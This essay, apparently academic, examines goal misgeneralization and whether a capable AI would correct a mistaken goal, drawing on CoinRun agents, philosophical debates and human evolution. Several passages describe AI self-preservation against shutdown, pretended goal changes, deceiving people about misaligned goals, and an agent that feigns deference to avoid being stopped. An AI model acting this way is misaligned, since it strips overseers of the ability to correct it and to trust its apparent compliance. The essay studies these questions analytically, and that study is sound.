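Some agents plan by generating possible future states and choosing one to aim for. Such an agent represents its target separately from its skill at reaching it, so it has something to evaluate and reject, which the CoinRun agent apparently lacks. In *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao (2025) found that most of these planning agents accept the targets they generate without checking them, even when the targets are impossible to reach. Zhao added an evaluator, modeled on how the human brain rejects delusional intentions, that learns to estimate whether a target is feasible. Rejecting infeasible targets significantly improved the performance of several kinds of planning agent.

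Zhao's agents examine their targets before acting on them, which the other agents here cannot do, but their evaluator checks whether a target is feasible, not whether the designers intended it. In CoinRun, the right-hand end of the level is feasible, so an agent with such an evaluator would have no reason to reject it. If the agent could not reach the coin, the evaluator would reject the intended target and keep the proxy.

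### Evidence, alternatives and reasons

The agents differ in whether they had evidence of an error, whether they represented an alternative to what they were doing, and whether anything made them act on it.

| Agent | Evidence of error | Representation of alternatives | Reason to change course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sphere-visiting agent | Penalties in its input | A remembered correct route, in one test | None while the bot was visible |
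| Tree Gridworld agent | Falling reward, available only to the training algorithm | None demonstrated | Continued training on the reward |
| ACE | None, but it detected an ambiguity | Two reward functions | A person's choice, built into further training |
| Help-seeking CoinRun agent | Uncertainty, mostly at the wall | Apparently none that included the coin | A rule for calling the expert |
| Zhao's planning agents | Low estimated feasibility | Several possible targets | A rule for rejecting infeasible targets |

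Greater capability should make evidence of error easier to obtain. The sphere-visiting agent needed its reward as an input, but a system with a good model of CoinRun could infer from the screen alone that a level should already have ended. More capable agents are probably also better at representing alternatives, since Richens and colleagues' theorem suggests that a general agent would be unlikely to leave the coin out of its model entirely. But to consider that the designers might have wanted the coin, an agent would need some understanding of the designers as well as the game.

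It is much less clear that capability gives an agent a reason to change course. Designers built that response into ACE, the help-seeking agent and Zhao's planners, and in Tree Gridworld it came from continued training on a correct reward. The sphere-visiting agent in the small, flat world comes closest to an exception, because it learned to test different orders without a special rule for this. But training rewarded it directly for finding the right order, so its response to penalties served the target it was already being trained to pursue.

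These cases show that an agent can have evidence of a mistake and a better route in memory and still carry on. They can't establish that a reason to revise must always come from outside, because none of the agents could reflect on its goals, and nobody varied general capability while keeping everything else the same. Bhoopchand and colleagues suggest training with partners of varying quality, including some whose objectives differ from the agent's, so that it learns whom to follow and when to explore alone. Penalties would then be useful in a way they weren't in the original training, because distrusting a bad partner would earn reward.

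## Arguments over whether a general intelligence would correct a mistaken goal

None of the small agents could reflect on its goals, so the claim that reflection would correct a mistaken goal rests on philosophical argument. Its defenders argue that any system capable enough to be very dangerous could also question what it is doing. Most critics accept this but doubt that the system would have a reason to change its goal.

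### Stepping outside the task

Müller and Cannon use the example of chess to argue that a game-playing program could become dangerous only by reasoning outside the frame of the game, and that it could then also question its goal. The idea of a frame comes from a long-standing puzzle in AI about how a system can tell what is relevant to its situation.

They compare a foot soldier, who works within one frame, with a general, who moves between several. The soldier looks for good ways to follow orders, and his problem of fighting and staying alive stays much the same throughout the battle. The general has to keep working out what the problem is as the battle changes, and may decide to lose one battle to win the war.

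The computer scientist Stuart Russell has argued that a robot sent to fetch coffee would protect itself without anyone programming it to, because it couldn't fetch coffee if it were dead. Müller and Cannon reply that a robot able to realize this is already considering its own survival as well as the coffee, and they see no principled reason why its realizations should stop there.

They develop the point with an imaginary Go program called AlphaGo+++, which has superhuman instrumental intelligence. The standard argument for existential risk requires the program to have some thoughts but apparently not others. These are four of each:

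| Supposedly accessible to the program | Supposedly inaccessible |
|---|---|
| I can win by bribing my opponent, so I will rob a bank. | Winning by better play is more honorable than winning by bribery. |
| I cannot win if I am turned off. | I am responsible for my actions. |
| Dominating the world would help me achieve my goals. | Dominating the world may cause suffering and violate rights. |
| Killing all humans would improve my chances of winning. | Some things are more important than my winning at Go. |

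Müller and Cannon call the line between the two lists arbitrary. But they also suggest there may be a continuum from strictly instrumental intelligence to unlimited reflection on goals, and they leave open whether designers could build a system somewhere in between.

The two lists make it hard to believe that a program could understand banks, bribes and power stations but have no concept of suffering. The general is a weaker example. She changes her mind about which battles to fight because she wants to win the war, and she never gives up that goal. Widening the frame helps her choose better means and drop subgoals that no longer help her win. The example doesn't show that it would also lead an agent to give up its final goal.

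AIXI, a mathematical model of an agent that maximizes reward across a very wide range of environments, suggests that an agent can be good at pursuing a goal without being able to reflect on it. Müller and Cannon themselves note that AIXI cannot revise its reward function. But because AIXI never reflects on its goal, it doesn't show that a system could reflect on its goal and still keep it. It also needs more computation than any real machine could supply, so it provides little evidence about the systems people will build.

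### A scientist playing CoinRun

A second argument for correction is based on the skills that science requires. Dearnaley argues in *Requirements for a Basin of Attraction to Alignment* and in earlier writing that an AI capable of research must be able to handle uncertainty about its own goals. Research requires considering several hypotheses at once, recognizing when a model no longer applies, and finding safe experiments that need few resources to distinguish the hypotheses.

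Suppose an AI with these skills has trained on ordinary CoinRun levels and then comes across a coin halfway along. Dearnaley expects it to notice that its past rewards fit two hypotheses, that the goal is the coin and that it is the far right. The training record favors neither, so the odds start roughly even. The AI should then experiment by trying each target or asking a human. If it asks someone who is right 95% of the time and the person says "the coin", the odds become 19 to 1 in favor of the coin.

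Dearnaley concludes that an agent capable of this is unlikely to suffer seriously from goal misgeneralization. An agent without this ability could not do science, so it could not improve itself and would be much less dangerous. Dearnaley allows exceptions for an AI with superhuman powers of persuasion or control of weapons.

This is a good argument that a scientifically capable AI would detect the ambiguity. ACE, a far simpler system, found both candidate goals in CoinRun. Trying each target would be less informative than asking, because an agent that has finished training no longer receives rewards it could compare. It would have to rely on indirect clues, such as the level ending when it touches the coin, as happened in training.

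It is less clear that the agent would apply its scientific skills to its own goal. In Langosco and colleagues' CoinRun network, the part that estimated value did not control the agent's moves. A more capable system could similarly reason well about physics without that reasoning controlling what it pursues.

The agent would also have to treat what its designers wanted as a guide to what it should do. Dearnaley assumes this, since the argument covers only value learners, which treat what people want as unknown, try to learn it, and act on their best current estimate. Dearnaley predicts disaster if a scientifically capable AI instead has a fixed goal that humans wrote into it. So even this optimistic argument doesn't claim that intelligence alone would correct a mistaken goal.

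### Four ways to keep a goal

Müller and Cannon consider four reasons why a superintelligence might keep a bad goal: it cannot reflect on its goals, it can but never does, it reflects on them but never revises them, or it revises them but does not act on the revision. They reject all four because humans sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly. Häggström considers the same four possibilities but rejects only two outright.

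He agrees that a superintelligence would be able to reflect on its goals, because it would otherwise lack an ability that humans have. He also rejects the idea that it might revise a goal without acting on the revision, because he defines an AI's goal as whatever it acts to achieve. That definition rules out the possibility, but in a real network built like the CoinRun one, a change in what it evaluates as best might not change what it does.

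Häggström thinks a superintelligence would very likely reflect on its instrumental goals, because choosing good ones is part of planning well, but he regards the question as open for final goals. Humans seem to step back and consider their lives more than other animals do, which might suggest that a superintelligence would do so even more. He calls this a wild extrapolation, however, and says the answer may depend on how people design the AI.

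In *LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover misalignments by default*, Herd (2025) gives a more specific reason to expect reflection. A system working on a long task has to keep checking what each subgoal was for, so that it can return to the larger goal when it finishes. If it keeps tracing subgoals back to larger goals, it reaches a top-level goal that training has defined only implicitly, and it may try to work out what that goal is. Herd considers the outcome very hard to predict. To decide what its goals imply, the system might consider situations unlike any it trained on, such as being in charge of the world. Reflection could then produce new goal misgeneralization instead of correcting the old.

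Häggström's main disagreement with Müller and Cannon is over whether a superintelligence that reflected on its final goal would revise it. He imagines an AI whose goal is to maximize the number of paperclips, and which is considering whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. It needs a criterion to compare the two goals, and since it hasn't changed its goal yet, that criterion is still the number of paperclips. Switching to ecosystems would normally mean fewer paperclips, so it keeps its original goal. Writers on AI risk call this tendency goal integrity.

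The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent system could not rise above its narrow view and recognize that ecosystems matter more than paperclips. Häggström replied that if it did, its goal was never simply to maximize paperclips, but must have been something like "make paperclips until you find a worthier goal, then pursue that." He later conceded that this reply is somewhat circular, because it assumes that stable final goals are possible, which is part of what his critics question.

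### Changing a goal in order to serve it

Even an agent that judges every change by its present goal will sometimes change that goal. In Häggström's example, a more powerful AI that cares about ecosystems captures a paperclip maximizer and can read its code. If the maximizer refuses to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems, the captor will destroy it and every paperclip the captor finds. If it agrees, the captor will maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips. Agreeing leads to more paperclips, so the maximizer rewrites its goal.

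Häggström notes that the example works under causal and evidential decision theory, the two classical theories of rational choice. It seems not to work under functional decision theory, a newer and controversial approach developed partly in the hope of making agents immune to such blackmail.

*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes less violent cases. Suppose an AI promises to reward Alice if she cooperates. Once she has cooperated, the AI gains nothing by rewarding her, so Alice expects it to break its promise and refuses to cooperate. If her cooperation is worth 10 paperclips to the AI and the reward would use up 3, the AI misses out on a net gain of 7. It could get those 7 paperclips by visibly changing its goal so that it also cares about keeping its word.

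Miller and colleagues identify three conditions that probably hold in most such cases:

1. The AI expects to do better by its old goal if it changes it.
2. It cares how other agents will treat it.
3. Other agents can at least partly observe its goal.

An AI that is by far the most powerful agent has no competitive reason to change its goal. Miller and colleagues expect an AI with a few strong rivals to make some changes, and an AI with many equally strong competitors to replace its original goal almost entirely with one suited to survival.

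One paper opens with a fictional story about a paperclip-making AI that realizes its programmers will probably turn it off. It can't credibly promise to look after them, so it rewrites its goal to give their wishes as much weight as paperclips. It later becomes powerful enough to turn everyone into paperclips, but no longer wants to.

The story describes how a mistaken goal might improve while an AI is still weak. But the new goal depends on what the other agents want and can verify, and may be unrelated to what the designers intended. The improvement also depends on people being able to tell a real change from a pretended one. Thorstad, who is otherwise skeptical of arguments that AI will be misaligned, acknowledges that misaligned goals are hard to detect, partly because a system with such goals may have an incentive to deceive people about them.

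### Whether the old goal has to be the judge

Häggström's argument depends on the agent using its present goal to decide whether to keep that goal. Müller and Cannon cite a remark by the philosopher Olav Vassend that nothing in formal decision theory prevents an agent from updating its goals without changing its beliefs. The theory covers how to act on given goals, so it doesn't recommend changing them either.

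Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that abandoning a goal does not violate instrumental rationality, which requires an agent to take the means to the goals it has. A paperclip maximizer has not neglected its goal before giving it up, and afterwards it no longer has that goal, so it has no obligation to pursue the means to it. On this view, dropping the goal is not instrumentally irrational at any point, even though keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it.

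The timing argument seems to work best when a goal lapses. Deliberately rewriting a goal is different, because the agent acts while it still has the old goal. If the maximizer is about to press a button that would make it care about ecosystems, it can foresee that pressing it will lead to fewer paperclips, which is a reason not to press it under its current goal. Even if Southan and colleagues are right that an agent can abandon a goal without irrationality, an agent that drops "reach the right-hand end" still has no particular reason to take up "get the coin."

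Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* applies decision theory to agents with randomly selected desires and finds that instrumental rationality biases them towards choices that preserve those desires. This supports Häggström's expectation, but only as a tendency.

Dearnaley argues that it is pointless for an AI to consult its old goal when deciding whether to replace it. Let U be the process the AI now uses to choose among outcomes, and U′ a proposed replacement. The AI will reject the switch if it evaluates it with U and accept it if it uses U′. It could predict both results without knowing which process is better, so neither gives it any information. To decide, it should gather evidence about which process is closer to U*, the one its creators would have wanted it to have if they had been more capable.

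The exceptions described by Miller and colleagues show that an agent using U to evaluate a switch would not always reject it. More importantly, the evaluation is uninformative only about closeness to U*. It is fully informative about whether switching will produce more paperclips, which is what matters to a paperclip maximizer. An agent would find consulting U pointless only if it already cared about what its creators would have wanted.

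### Ability without a motive

In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, the philosopher Dung distinguishes the ability to reconsider a goal from a motive to change it. He accepts Müller and Cannon's reasons for thinking that a superintelligence would probably have this ability. It might be better than anyone at writing ethics papers and answering questions about what it ought to do. But the orthogonality thesis concerns what a system ultimately wants, and a system can answer such questions correctly without caring about the answers.

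Dung uses the same distinction against the philosopher Peter Railton, who suggests that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to ethical considerations may depend on each other. If so, it would be difficult to build a highly intelligent system that was bad at moral reasoning. Dung replies that this would still be a conclusion about the system's abilities. His reply assumes that something can motivate a superintelligence only if it contributes to the system's existing goals. Someone who thinks that reasoning can create new motives would reject that assumption, and Dung presents his defense as conditional on it.

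The distinction also helps answer the challenge about AlphaGo+++. Häggström points out that a thought can be "accessible" to a system in a weak sense, meaning the system can consider whether the thought is true, or in a strong sense, meaning it can also conclude that it is. Every thought on both lists is accessible to a superintelligence in the weak sense, but more intelligence can make a false thought, such as "the moon is made of green cheese," less accessible in the strong sense.

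Häggström takes "better" to mean "leading to more wins" for an agent that cares only about winning at Go. In that sense, keeping a promise is not better than breaking it, other things being equal, because keeping it makes no difference to the number of wins. On this account, the agent rejects the claim that keeping the promise is better because it reasons correctly.

The list for AlphaGo+++ leaves out the thought that matters most in goal misgeneralization, that the designers wanted something else. This is an ordinary fact about people, so a capable enough CoinRun player could come to believe that its designers wanted the coin, whatever its own goal was. Thorstad objects that we cannot simply assume a superintelligent agent would have a primitive understanding of human instructions. That is a fair point about whether an agent would recognize the mistake, but many people who worry about AI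 do not make that assumption. *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, a forum post, attributes to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky the view that a superintelligence would understand that its programmers regarded its goal as a mistake, but would not care.

Moral facts could give an agent the missing motive to correct its goal. According to Häggström, this requires that objective moral truths exist, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and that any such agent that learns them necessarily acts on them. He calls this combination the Moral Realism Tall Order and accepts that it would defeat most of his argument, but he is skeptical that it holds.

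Dung questions whether the last requirement gives as much protection as it appears to. Some philosophers hold that anyone who sincerely judges an action to be right is necessarily motivated to do it. Dung reads this as a claim about what counts as a sincere moral judgment. If a superintelligence said that killing was wrong and then killed everyone, these philosophers could say that it had never sincerely judged killing to be wrong, but its behavior would be just as dangerous.

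Moral knowledge also does not necessarily lead a system to the goal its designers intended. According to *Against Coercion (2026)*, if moral realism is true and a future AI is a genuine moral agent, it will adopt the objective values whether or not its designers want it to.

### Agents that are not yet value learners

A value learner that switches from the right-hand end to the coin keeps its final goal of doing what people want and changes only its belief about what that is. Miller and colleagues make the same point about an AI whose goal calls for one thing if a mathematical conjecture is true and another if it is false. When the AI finds a proof, it starts acting differently without needing to rewrite its goal. This kind of correction is therefore compatible with Häggström's argument for goal integrity.

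If a value learner has to acquire its more general goal through training, it could acquire a proxy instead, such as doing what people approve of when they are watching. A system with that proxy goal might study people's preferences carefully and still pursue the wrong thing.

Dearnaley tries to extend the case for correction to agents that do not start as value learners, proposing that goals close enough to the right ones lie in a "basin of attraction." An AI inside the basin would work out that it ought to learn what humans want, and its goals would then move toward the right ones. For this to happen, the AI must be willing to update U, it must care what people want while doing so, and its repeated updates must bring it closer to their values overall without taking it out of the basin.

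The argument meant to persuade the AI is that living things get their purposes from evolution, while artifacts get theirs from their makers. Dearnaley's earlier post, *Alignment has a Basin of Attraction*, describes misalignment in an artificial agent as a design flaw that ought to be corrected, as in any other constructed object. An AI that understood this would conclude that its purpose was to do what its creators would have wanted if they had been more capable.

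This reasoning confuses two senses of "purpose," the reason someone made a thing and what the thing itself aims at. In the first sense, the CoinRun agent's purpose was always to get the coin, but this had no effect on where it ran. A more intelligent agent could know why people had made it, but would need some further reason to adopt that purpose as its own.

Dearnaley largely concedes this. An AI as self-interested as an evolved creature might accept the whole argument and reply that it was content to be a mistake. An AI that cared much more about its creators than about itself would agree to the correction. Part of the basin's edge lies between these two cases, where self-interest and care for its creators balance. Dearnaley believes that the basin is more than infinitesimally wide but does not measure it.

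Häggström describes a similar picture, suggested to him by the AI researcher Stuart Armstrong, in which an AI's goal is a point that may move as the AI reflects. The point could settle almost anywhere if the orthogonality thesis holds, but in only one place under the Moral Realism Tall Order. If the truth is in between, designers would need to find out which final positions are good and start the AI close enough to one of them. The goal that training produces would then matter even if reflection later changed it.

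### What it is worth to ask

A simple calculation shows how much depends on what an agent already cares about. Suppose a CoinRun player can reach either the coin or the right-hand edge, but not both. Reaching the target that counts as right for the player is worth 1, and reaching the other is worth 0. Before moving, the player can ask the designers which one they wanted. They always answer truthfully, but asking lowers its payoff by 0.1.

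Take a value learner that thinks the coin and the edge are equally likely to be what the designers wanted. If it picks one without asking, it expects

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5.

If it asks, it is sure to choose correctly and gets 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, so asking is clearly better. An agent that values only the edge gets 1 by going straight there, and 0.9 if it asks first and then goes there anyway. Learning more about the designers does not change these numbers.

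| What the agent values | What it believes the designers wanted | Best result without asking | Result if it asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whatever the designers wanted | Coin or edge, equally likely | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Whatever the designers wanted | The edge, with 95% confidence | 0.95 | 0.9 |
| Only the edge | Coin or edge, equally likely | 1 | 0.9 |
| Only the edge | The coin, with certainty | 1 | 0.9 |

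The second row shows that a value learner can also go wrong. If it gives the coin a probability p, it expects to get the larger of p and 1 − p without asking, so it asks only if p is between 0.1 and 0.9. An agent that is 95% confident that the target is the edge will not ask, and it will get 0 if the designers wanted the coin. Ordinary CoinRun training doesn't separate the two targets, so that confidence would have to come from something else, such as a network's bias towards simpler goals. Dearnaley's argument therefore holds only if the agent starts with reasonably balanced probabilities as well as the right kind of final goal.

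An agent doesn't have to be a pure value learner to benefit from asking. Suppose that it gives a weight w to reaching the edge for its own sake and 1 − w to reaching whatever the designers wanted, and that it again considers the coin and the edge equally likely. Going to the edge without asking is worth

w + 0.5(1 − w) = 0.5 + 0.5w.

If w is below 0.5, it will go for the coin when the designers say that they wanted it. Asking is then worth

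0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (1 − w) − 0.1 = 0.9 − 0.5w.

Asking is better when w is less than 0.4, so with these numbers an agent could want the edge for its own sake to a considerable degree and still accept correction. This is a small version of Dearnaley's basin, and its boundary depends on how much the agent loses by asking and on what the agent believes.

An agent may ask without caring about the answer. Suppose the designers stopped 20% of the players that failed to ask. An agent that valued only the edge would then have an expected value of 0.8 without asking. It would do better to ask if it could ignore the answer and still reach the edge for 0.9. To distinguish this agent from a value learner, the designers would have to see what it did after they said "the coin."

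The agents in the first and third rows of the table have the same beliefs and face the same cost. They differ only in whether the designers' answer affects what is worth 1 to them. Dearnaley must assume that the answer does affect this, which is what makes an agent a value learner. Häggström and Dung must assume that the agent already values the edge for its own sake and uses that value to decide whether to change.

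Müller and Cannon could object that the calculation treats the agent's values as fixed, when a general intelligence could ask whether reaching the edge should be worth 1. The calculation can't rule this out, because it assumes those values. But in the last row the agent is already certain that the designers wanted the coin, so learning more about their wishes could not change its choice, and reflection would have to change what the agent values.

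## The human case

Humans are the only undisputed example of general intelligence, and both sides of the debate cite them. One side points out that people understand what natural selection favored in their ancestors and mostly ignore it. The other side points out that people examine their goals and sometimes give them up.

### Evolution as a training process

Langosco and colleagues use human evolution to illustrate how a proxy can replace the original goal. They describe evolution as optimizing for genetic fitness, roughly an organism's success in passing on its genes. Yet people tend to care more about food or love than about the number of their descendants. In this analogy, natural selection corresponds to training, fitness to the reward, and human desires to the behavioral objective. Food, love and social status generally helped our ancestors reproduce. Contraception separates sex from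 reproduction, much as moving the coin separates it from the end of the level.

Unlike the CoinRun agent, people can understand what has happened. A biologist can explain how sexual desire contributed to fitness and still use contraception without feeling that anything is wrong. Few people who learn the theory conclude that they ought to have as many children as possible. This is a real case of detecting the mismatch without revising the goal, whereas Shah and colleagues' example of an assistant that keeps booking restaurants for Alice is hypothetical.

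The human case therefore refutes the claim that any general intelligence will correct its goals once it discovers that they differ from what it was selected for. It is much weaker evidence about how often AI would fail to correct its goals, because all humans share one evolutionary history and so are not billions of independent cases. Evolution also has no intentions, so people who ignore fitness are not going against anyone's wishes, whereas an AI that ignored the coin would be going against its designers' wishes.

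### When a proxy earns more of the true reward

Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, propose an explanation for why evolution would produce animals that value things other than offspring. In their simulations, an agent learns from a reward function throughout its life, while an outer search, representing evolution, compares many reward functions by how much fitness the agent achieves with each.

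In one experiment, the agent is a bird in a 3-by-3 grid with three dead-end corridors. A worm lies at the end of one corridor, and the bird can't see it from any other square. When the bird eats the worm, a new one appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. Fitness is the number of worms the bird eats in 10,000 steps. The search covered rewards of the form

r = β_F φ_F + β_c φ_c, with φ_c = 1 − 1/c.

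Here φ_F is 1 when the bird has just eaten and 0 otherwise, and c is the number of steps since it last took the same action in the same situation. The first term rewards the bird for eating, and the second rewards it for doing something it has not done recently.

| Reward | β_F | β_c | Average number of worms eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating only | 1 | 0 | 1.086 |
| None, so the bird moves at random | 0 | 0 | 60.51 |
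| Best reward found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.70 |

With the best reward, the bird ate about 376 times as many worms as it did when only eating earned reward. Yet the best reward gives eating little weight, since eating a worm adds 0.147, while taking an action for the first time in 100 steps earns 0.989 × 0.99 ≈ 0.98.

The proxy helped because the bird had a poor model of its world. It planned as if its current observation contained everything relevant, so it could not account for which corridors it had already checked. It expected worms where it had found them before, and it got stuck when it was rewarded only for eating, but the reward for novelty kept it searching.

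Singh and colleagues stress that such rewards compensate for an agent's limitations. They quote Samuelson and Swinkels, who argue that an agent that fully understood the world would do strictly better by valuing descendants directly than by valuing eating and sex. In *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, Sorg, Lewis and Singh (2010) state that the designer of a limited agent can benefit from giving it goals that differ from the designer's own.

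People now understand reproduction well enough to pursue it directly, but they still have the appetites that helped their ancestors reproduce without that understanding. Greater intelligence can therefore make a proxy unnecessary without removing it.

The result does not carry over directly to CoinRun. The search was designed to find rewards other than fitness, whereas the CoinRun agent learned a proxy from a correct reward. The birds also lived in the same kind of environment that the search used, so their proxy kept working.

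Another of Singh and colleagues' experiments shows how a proxy can outweigh the goal it serves. An agent had to open boxes to find food, and in one version there was no food for the first half of its life. The best reward function rewarded opening boxes for its own sake, so the agent practiced early and was ready when the food appeared. Some other reward functions led agents to keep the boxes open even more of the time, but those agents didn't stop to eat.

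### What evolution shapes and what training shapes

The distinction between an outer search and learning within a lifetime is also central to Quintin Pope's criticism of the analogy. In *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, Pope argues that evolution acts on the genome, which determines how a brain learns, and has very little direct influence on what the brain ends up learning. Pope matches the parts of the two learning systems as follows:

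| Role | In humans | In AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sets up the learning process | Genome | Training code |
| Stores what the system has learned | Connections between neurons | Network weights |
| Applies it to the current situation | Brain activity | Network activity |

Gradient descent, the usual method of training a neural network, adjusts the weights directly. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, estimates that a brain making two updates per second makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation. What the brain has learned is then lost at death, except for what culture passes on, and natural selection slightly changes the mix of genes. The essay mainly argues against the prediction that AI capabilities will suddenly leap ahead, but this difference between gradient descent and natural selection also affects the argument about goals.

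Our distant ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, so evolution could not favor brains that formed values around it. Pope compares this to trying to land a plane at a particular airport when you can control only the shape of its fuselage at takeoff. An AI, by contrast, will presumably have some concept of human values during training, and gradient descent can act directly on what it values.

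Pope also denies that modern humans are a trained system in an unfamiliar environment, because each person starts learning afresh from modern experience. In this account, people like ice cream because evolution gave them reward circuits that respond to foods like it, and eating it activates those circuits and makes them want more. Pope concludes that developers should not reward AI systems for bad actions.

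These differences make human history a poor basis for predicting how an AI's goals will generalize, but they do not weaken the CoinRun result. Langosco and colleagues trained a single network on one kind of level and tested it on another without changing its weights. Pope says human history was not a transition of this kind. Applying Pope's lesson from ice cream would not have prevented the failure, because nobody rewarded the agent for running past the coin.

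Pope's criticism is weaker against the example of the biologist, which compares one person's goals before and after learning about evolution. The criticism may help explain why this knowledge changes the goals so little, since the desires existed before the concept of fitness did. An AI that understood its designers' intentions early enough for training to reward acting on them might turn out differently.

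Zvi Mowshowitz replies to Pope in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*. Pope had argued that if we understand the mechanism behind an event in human evolution, and it does not apply to AI, we should not refer to evolution at all when forecasting AI progress. Mowshowitz objects that this standard would rule out most or almost all arguments from comparable cases. Pope had illustrated the standard with an imaginary company whose cars explode because it uses landmines as hubcaps. Other carmakers could learn nothing about their own cars from those explosions. In a comment on Mowshowitz's reply, Pope says the example was meant to show that two situations can look similar but have completely different causes.

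Pope's standard seems reasonable when two cases share none of the same mechanism, but human evolution and goal misgeneralization share part of it. Human desires contributed to reproduction while evolution was shaping them, just as moving right led the agent to the coin in training, so neither process strongly favored the original goal over the proxy.

Other critics accept the analogy but draw the opposite conclusion. Jacob Cannell argues in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* that human intelligence has been an enormous success as measured by evolutionary fitness. If intelligent species commonly stopped pursuing fitness, Cannell would expect to find traces of extinct ones, such as the ruins of cities built by ancient relatives of elephants. But the lack of ruins may only mean that few species ever became that intelligent. Humans could also have succeeded so far while pursuing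 a proxy for fitness, just as the CoinRun agent did very well until the coin was moved.

In *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, Kaj Sotala defends the claim in the title and concludes that, to the extent that the analogy between evolution and AI training holds, AIs should be much more likely to do what they were selected for. On similar grounds, people who use contraception are arguably still acting on the desires that evolution favored. But the CoinRun agent is also doing what training favored when it runs past the coin, so this argument gives designers little reassurance.

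### People who give up a goal

Müller and Cannon treat people's revision of their goals as an empirical fact and count it against applying the orthogonality thesis to general intelligence. People often reflect on their goals when two conflict and they have to decide which matters more. Standard accounts of moral responsibility require a person to be able to respond to reasons for and against an action, including moral reasons.

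It is harder to tell whether people revise their final goals. Suppose a man gives up meat after finding out how farms treat animals. His behavior looks the same whether he has abandoned a final goal or has always cared about suffering and changed only his means when he learned that his diet conflicted with that concern.

Dung distinguishes the ability to revise a goal from a motive to do so, and suggests that the final goals of humans may be basic biological drives. People don't revise their goals of breathing and eating, so in this respect they would be no different from a superintelligence that never gave up its goal of making paperclips. Hunger strikers are a difficult case for this reply. They still feel hungry, so they still have the drive, but it no longer determines what they do. If a goal is whatever an agent acts to achieve, as Häggström defines it for AI, eating is not their goal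 during the strike.

Dung also replies that humans and AI systems may differ. In reinforcement learning, Dung argues, the reward function seems to determine a system's final goal, independently of how well the system reasons. CoinRun is a counterexample to the claim that reward determines the goal, because the agent was rewarded for getting the coin but pursued something else. The goal may still be independent of how well the system reasons, since the agent did not choose its target by reasoning. But if humans are too different from AI for their changes of goal to count as evidence, then their use of contraception, cited as evidence of indifference to fitness, should also count for less.

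Häggström, who thinks a superintelligence would rarely revise its final goal, attributes human flexibility about goals to confusion rather than greater intelligence. In his view, people worry about the meaning of life because they lack a clear view of their final goals, if they have any, so they try out different ones until something feels right. This also makes them easy for other people and their culture to influence. His example of a human as single-minded as a paperclip maximizer is a drug addict who robs his old mother to pay for the next dose.

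This explanation may apply to trained networks too. The maze network that Mini and colleagues studied went to the cheese in some mazes and towards the corner in others, and the two parts of the CoinRun network learned different proxies. If people are flexible because their goals are unclear or conflicting, a general AI produced by similar training might be more like a person than a paperclip maximizer. Its goals could change, though not necessarily towards what its designers intended.

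*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* treats conflict between values as an advantage. It describes an organism's values as "vicarious selectors", internal mechanisms that reject a harmful action before natural selection can eliminate the organism. A bitter taste, for example, makes an animal spit out a berry that might be poisonous. Humans have many of these mechanisms and don't maximize any single quantity. A hungry person eats without restraint and later remembers wanting to lose weight. When an extreme course of action satisfies one value, others usually count against it.

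This gives Müller and Cannon a plausible account of how people can question a goal without already having a perfect standard, by judging one of their values against the others. It also challenges Häggström's paperclip maximizer, whose only criterion is paperclips. The paper concludes that evolved intelligence is inherently value-laden.

But these values are still proxies, and the paper acknowledges that they sometimes fail, as when an animal eats a sweet fruit that turns out to be poisonous. According to the paper, natural selection eliminates organisms that make such mistakes systematically. This corrects populations over generations and does not require any individual to notice an error. Intelligence could therefore be inseparable from having some values, even if they are not the ones a designer intended.

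### Whose standard people return to

When people revise their goals by their own standards, they do not generally move closer to genetic fitness, and they sometimes move further away. A monk may reflect deeply on a strong evolved desire before taking a vow of celibacy. A couple may decide for moral reasons not to have children. Both are clear examples of what Müller and Cannon describe, and both reduce the number of descendants.

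The two uses of the human case are compatible, because people can revise their goals on moral grounds and still feel no obligation to the process that shaped them. Müller and Cannon's argument about existential risk may require only that reflection would lead an AI away from a terrible goal. Correcting goal misgeneralization requires more, because the AI would have to arrive at the particular goal its designers intended.

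People might respond differently to a designer who had wishes. Many religious believers try to live as they think their creator intended, and some give up important goals to do so. This shows that a general intelligence can treat its maker's intentions as a reason to change. But these believers typically love, fear or respect their creator already, which makes them more like value learners than like an agent whose only goal is to reach the right-hand end.

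## Language models that can state the intended goal

Unlike natural selection, the companies that train language models have intentions, and they write many of them down. A large language model can usually explain these written intentions and apply them to new cases, which no maze agent can do. Language models are also the most general AI systems that exist, so they are a more direct test than maze agents of whether a system that understands its intended goal will pursue it.

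Developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of documents, which teaches it language and a great deal of knowledge. They then train it to act as an assistant, partly by having it imitate good answers and partly through reinforcement learning. The reward may come from people who rate its answers, from another model that predicts their ratings, or from a program that checks the result. Training could introduce an unintended target at any stage, and outsiders rarely know exactly what earned reward. This makes it harder than in CoinRun to tell goal misgeneralization from reward misspecification.

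### Two early cases

In one example of goal misgeneralization published in 2022, Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion parameters, a prompt containing ten sample dialogues. In each dialogue, a computer evaluated an expression with exactly two unknowns, like x + y − 3, by asking a user for the values and then giving the answer. Gopher handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly. But when the expression was 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" and gave the answer, 8, only after the user replied.

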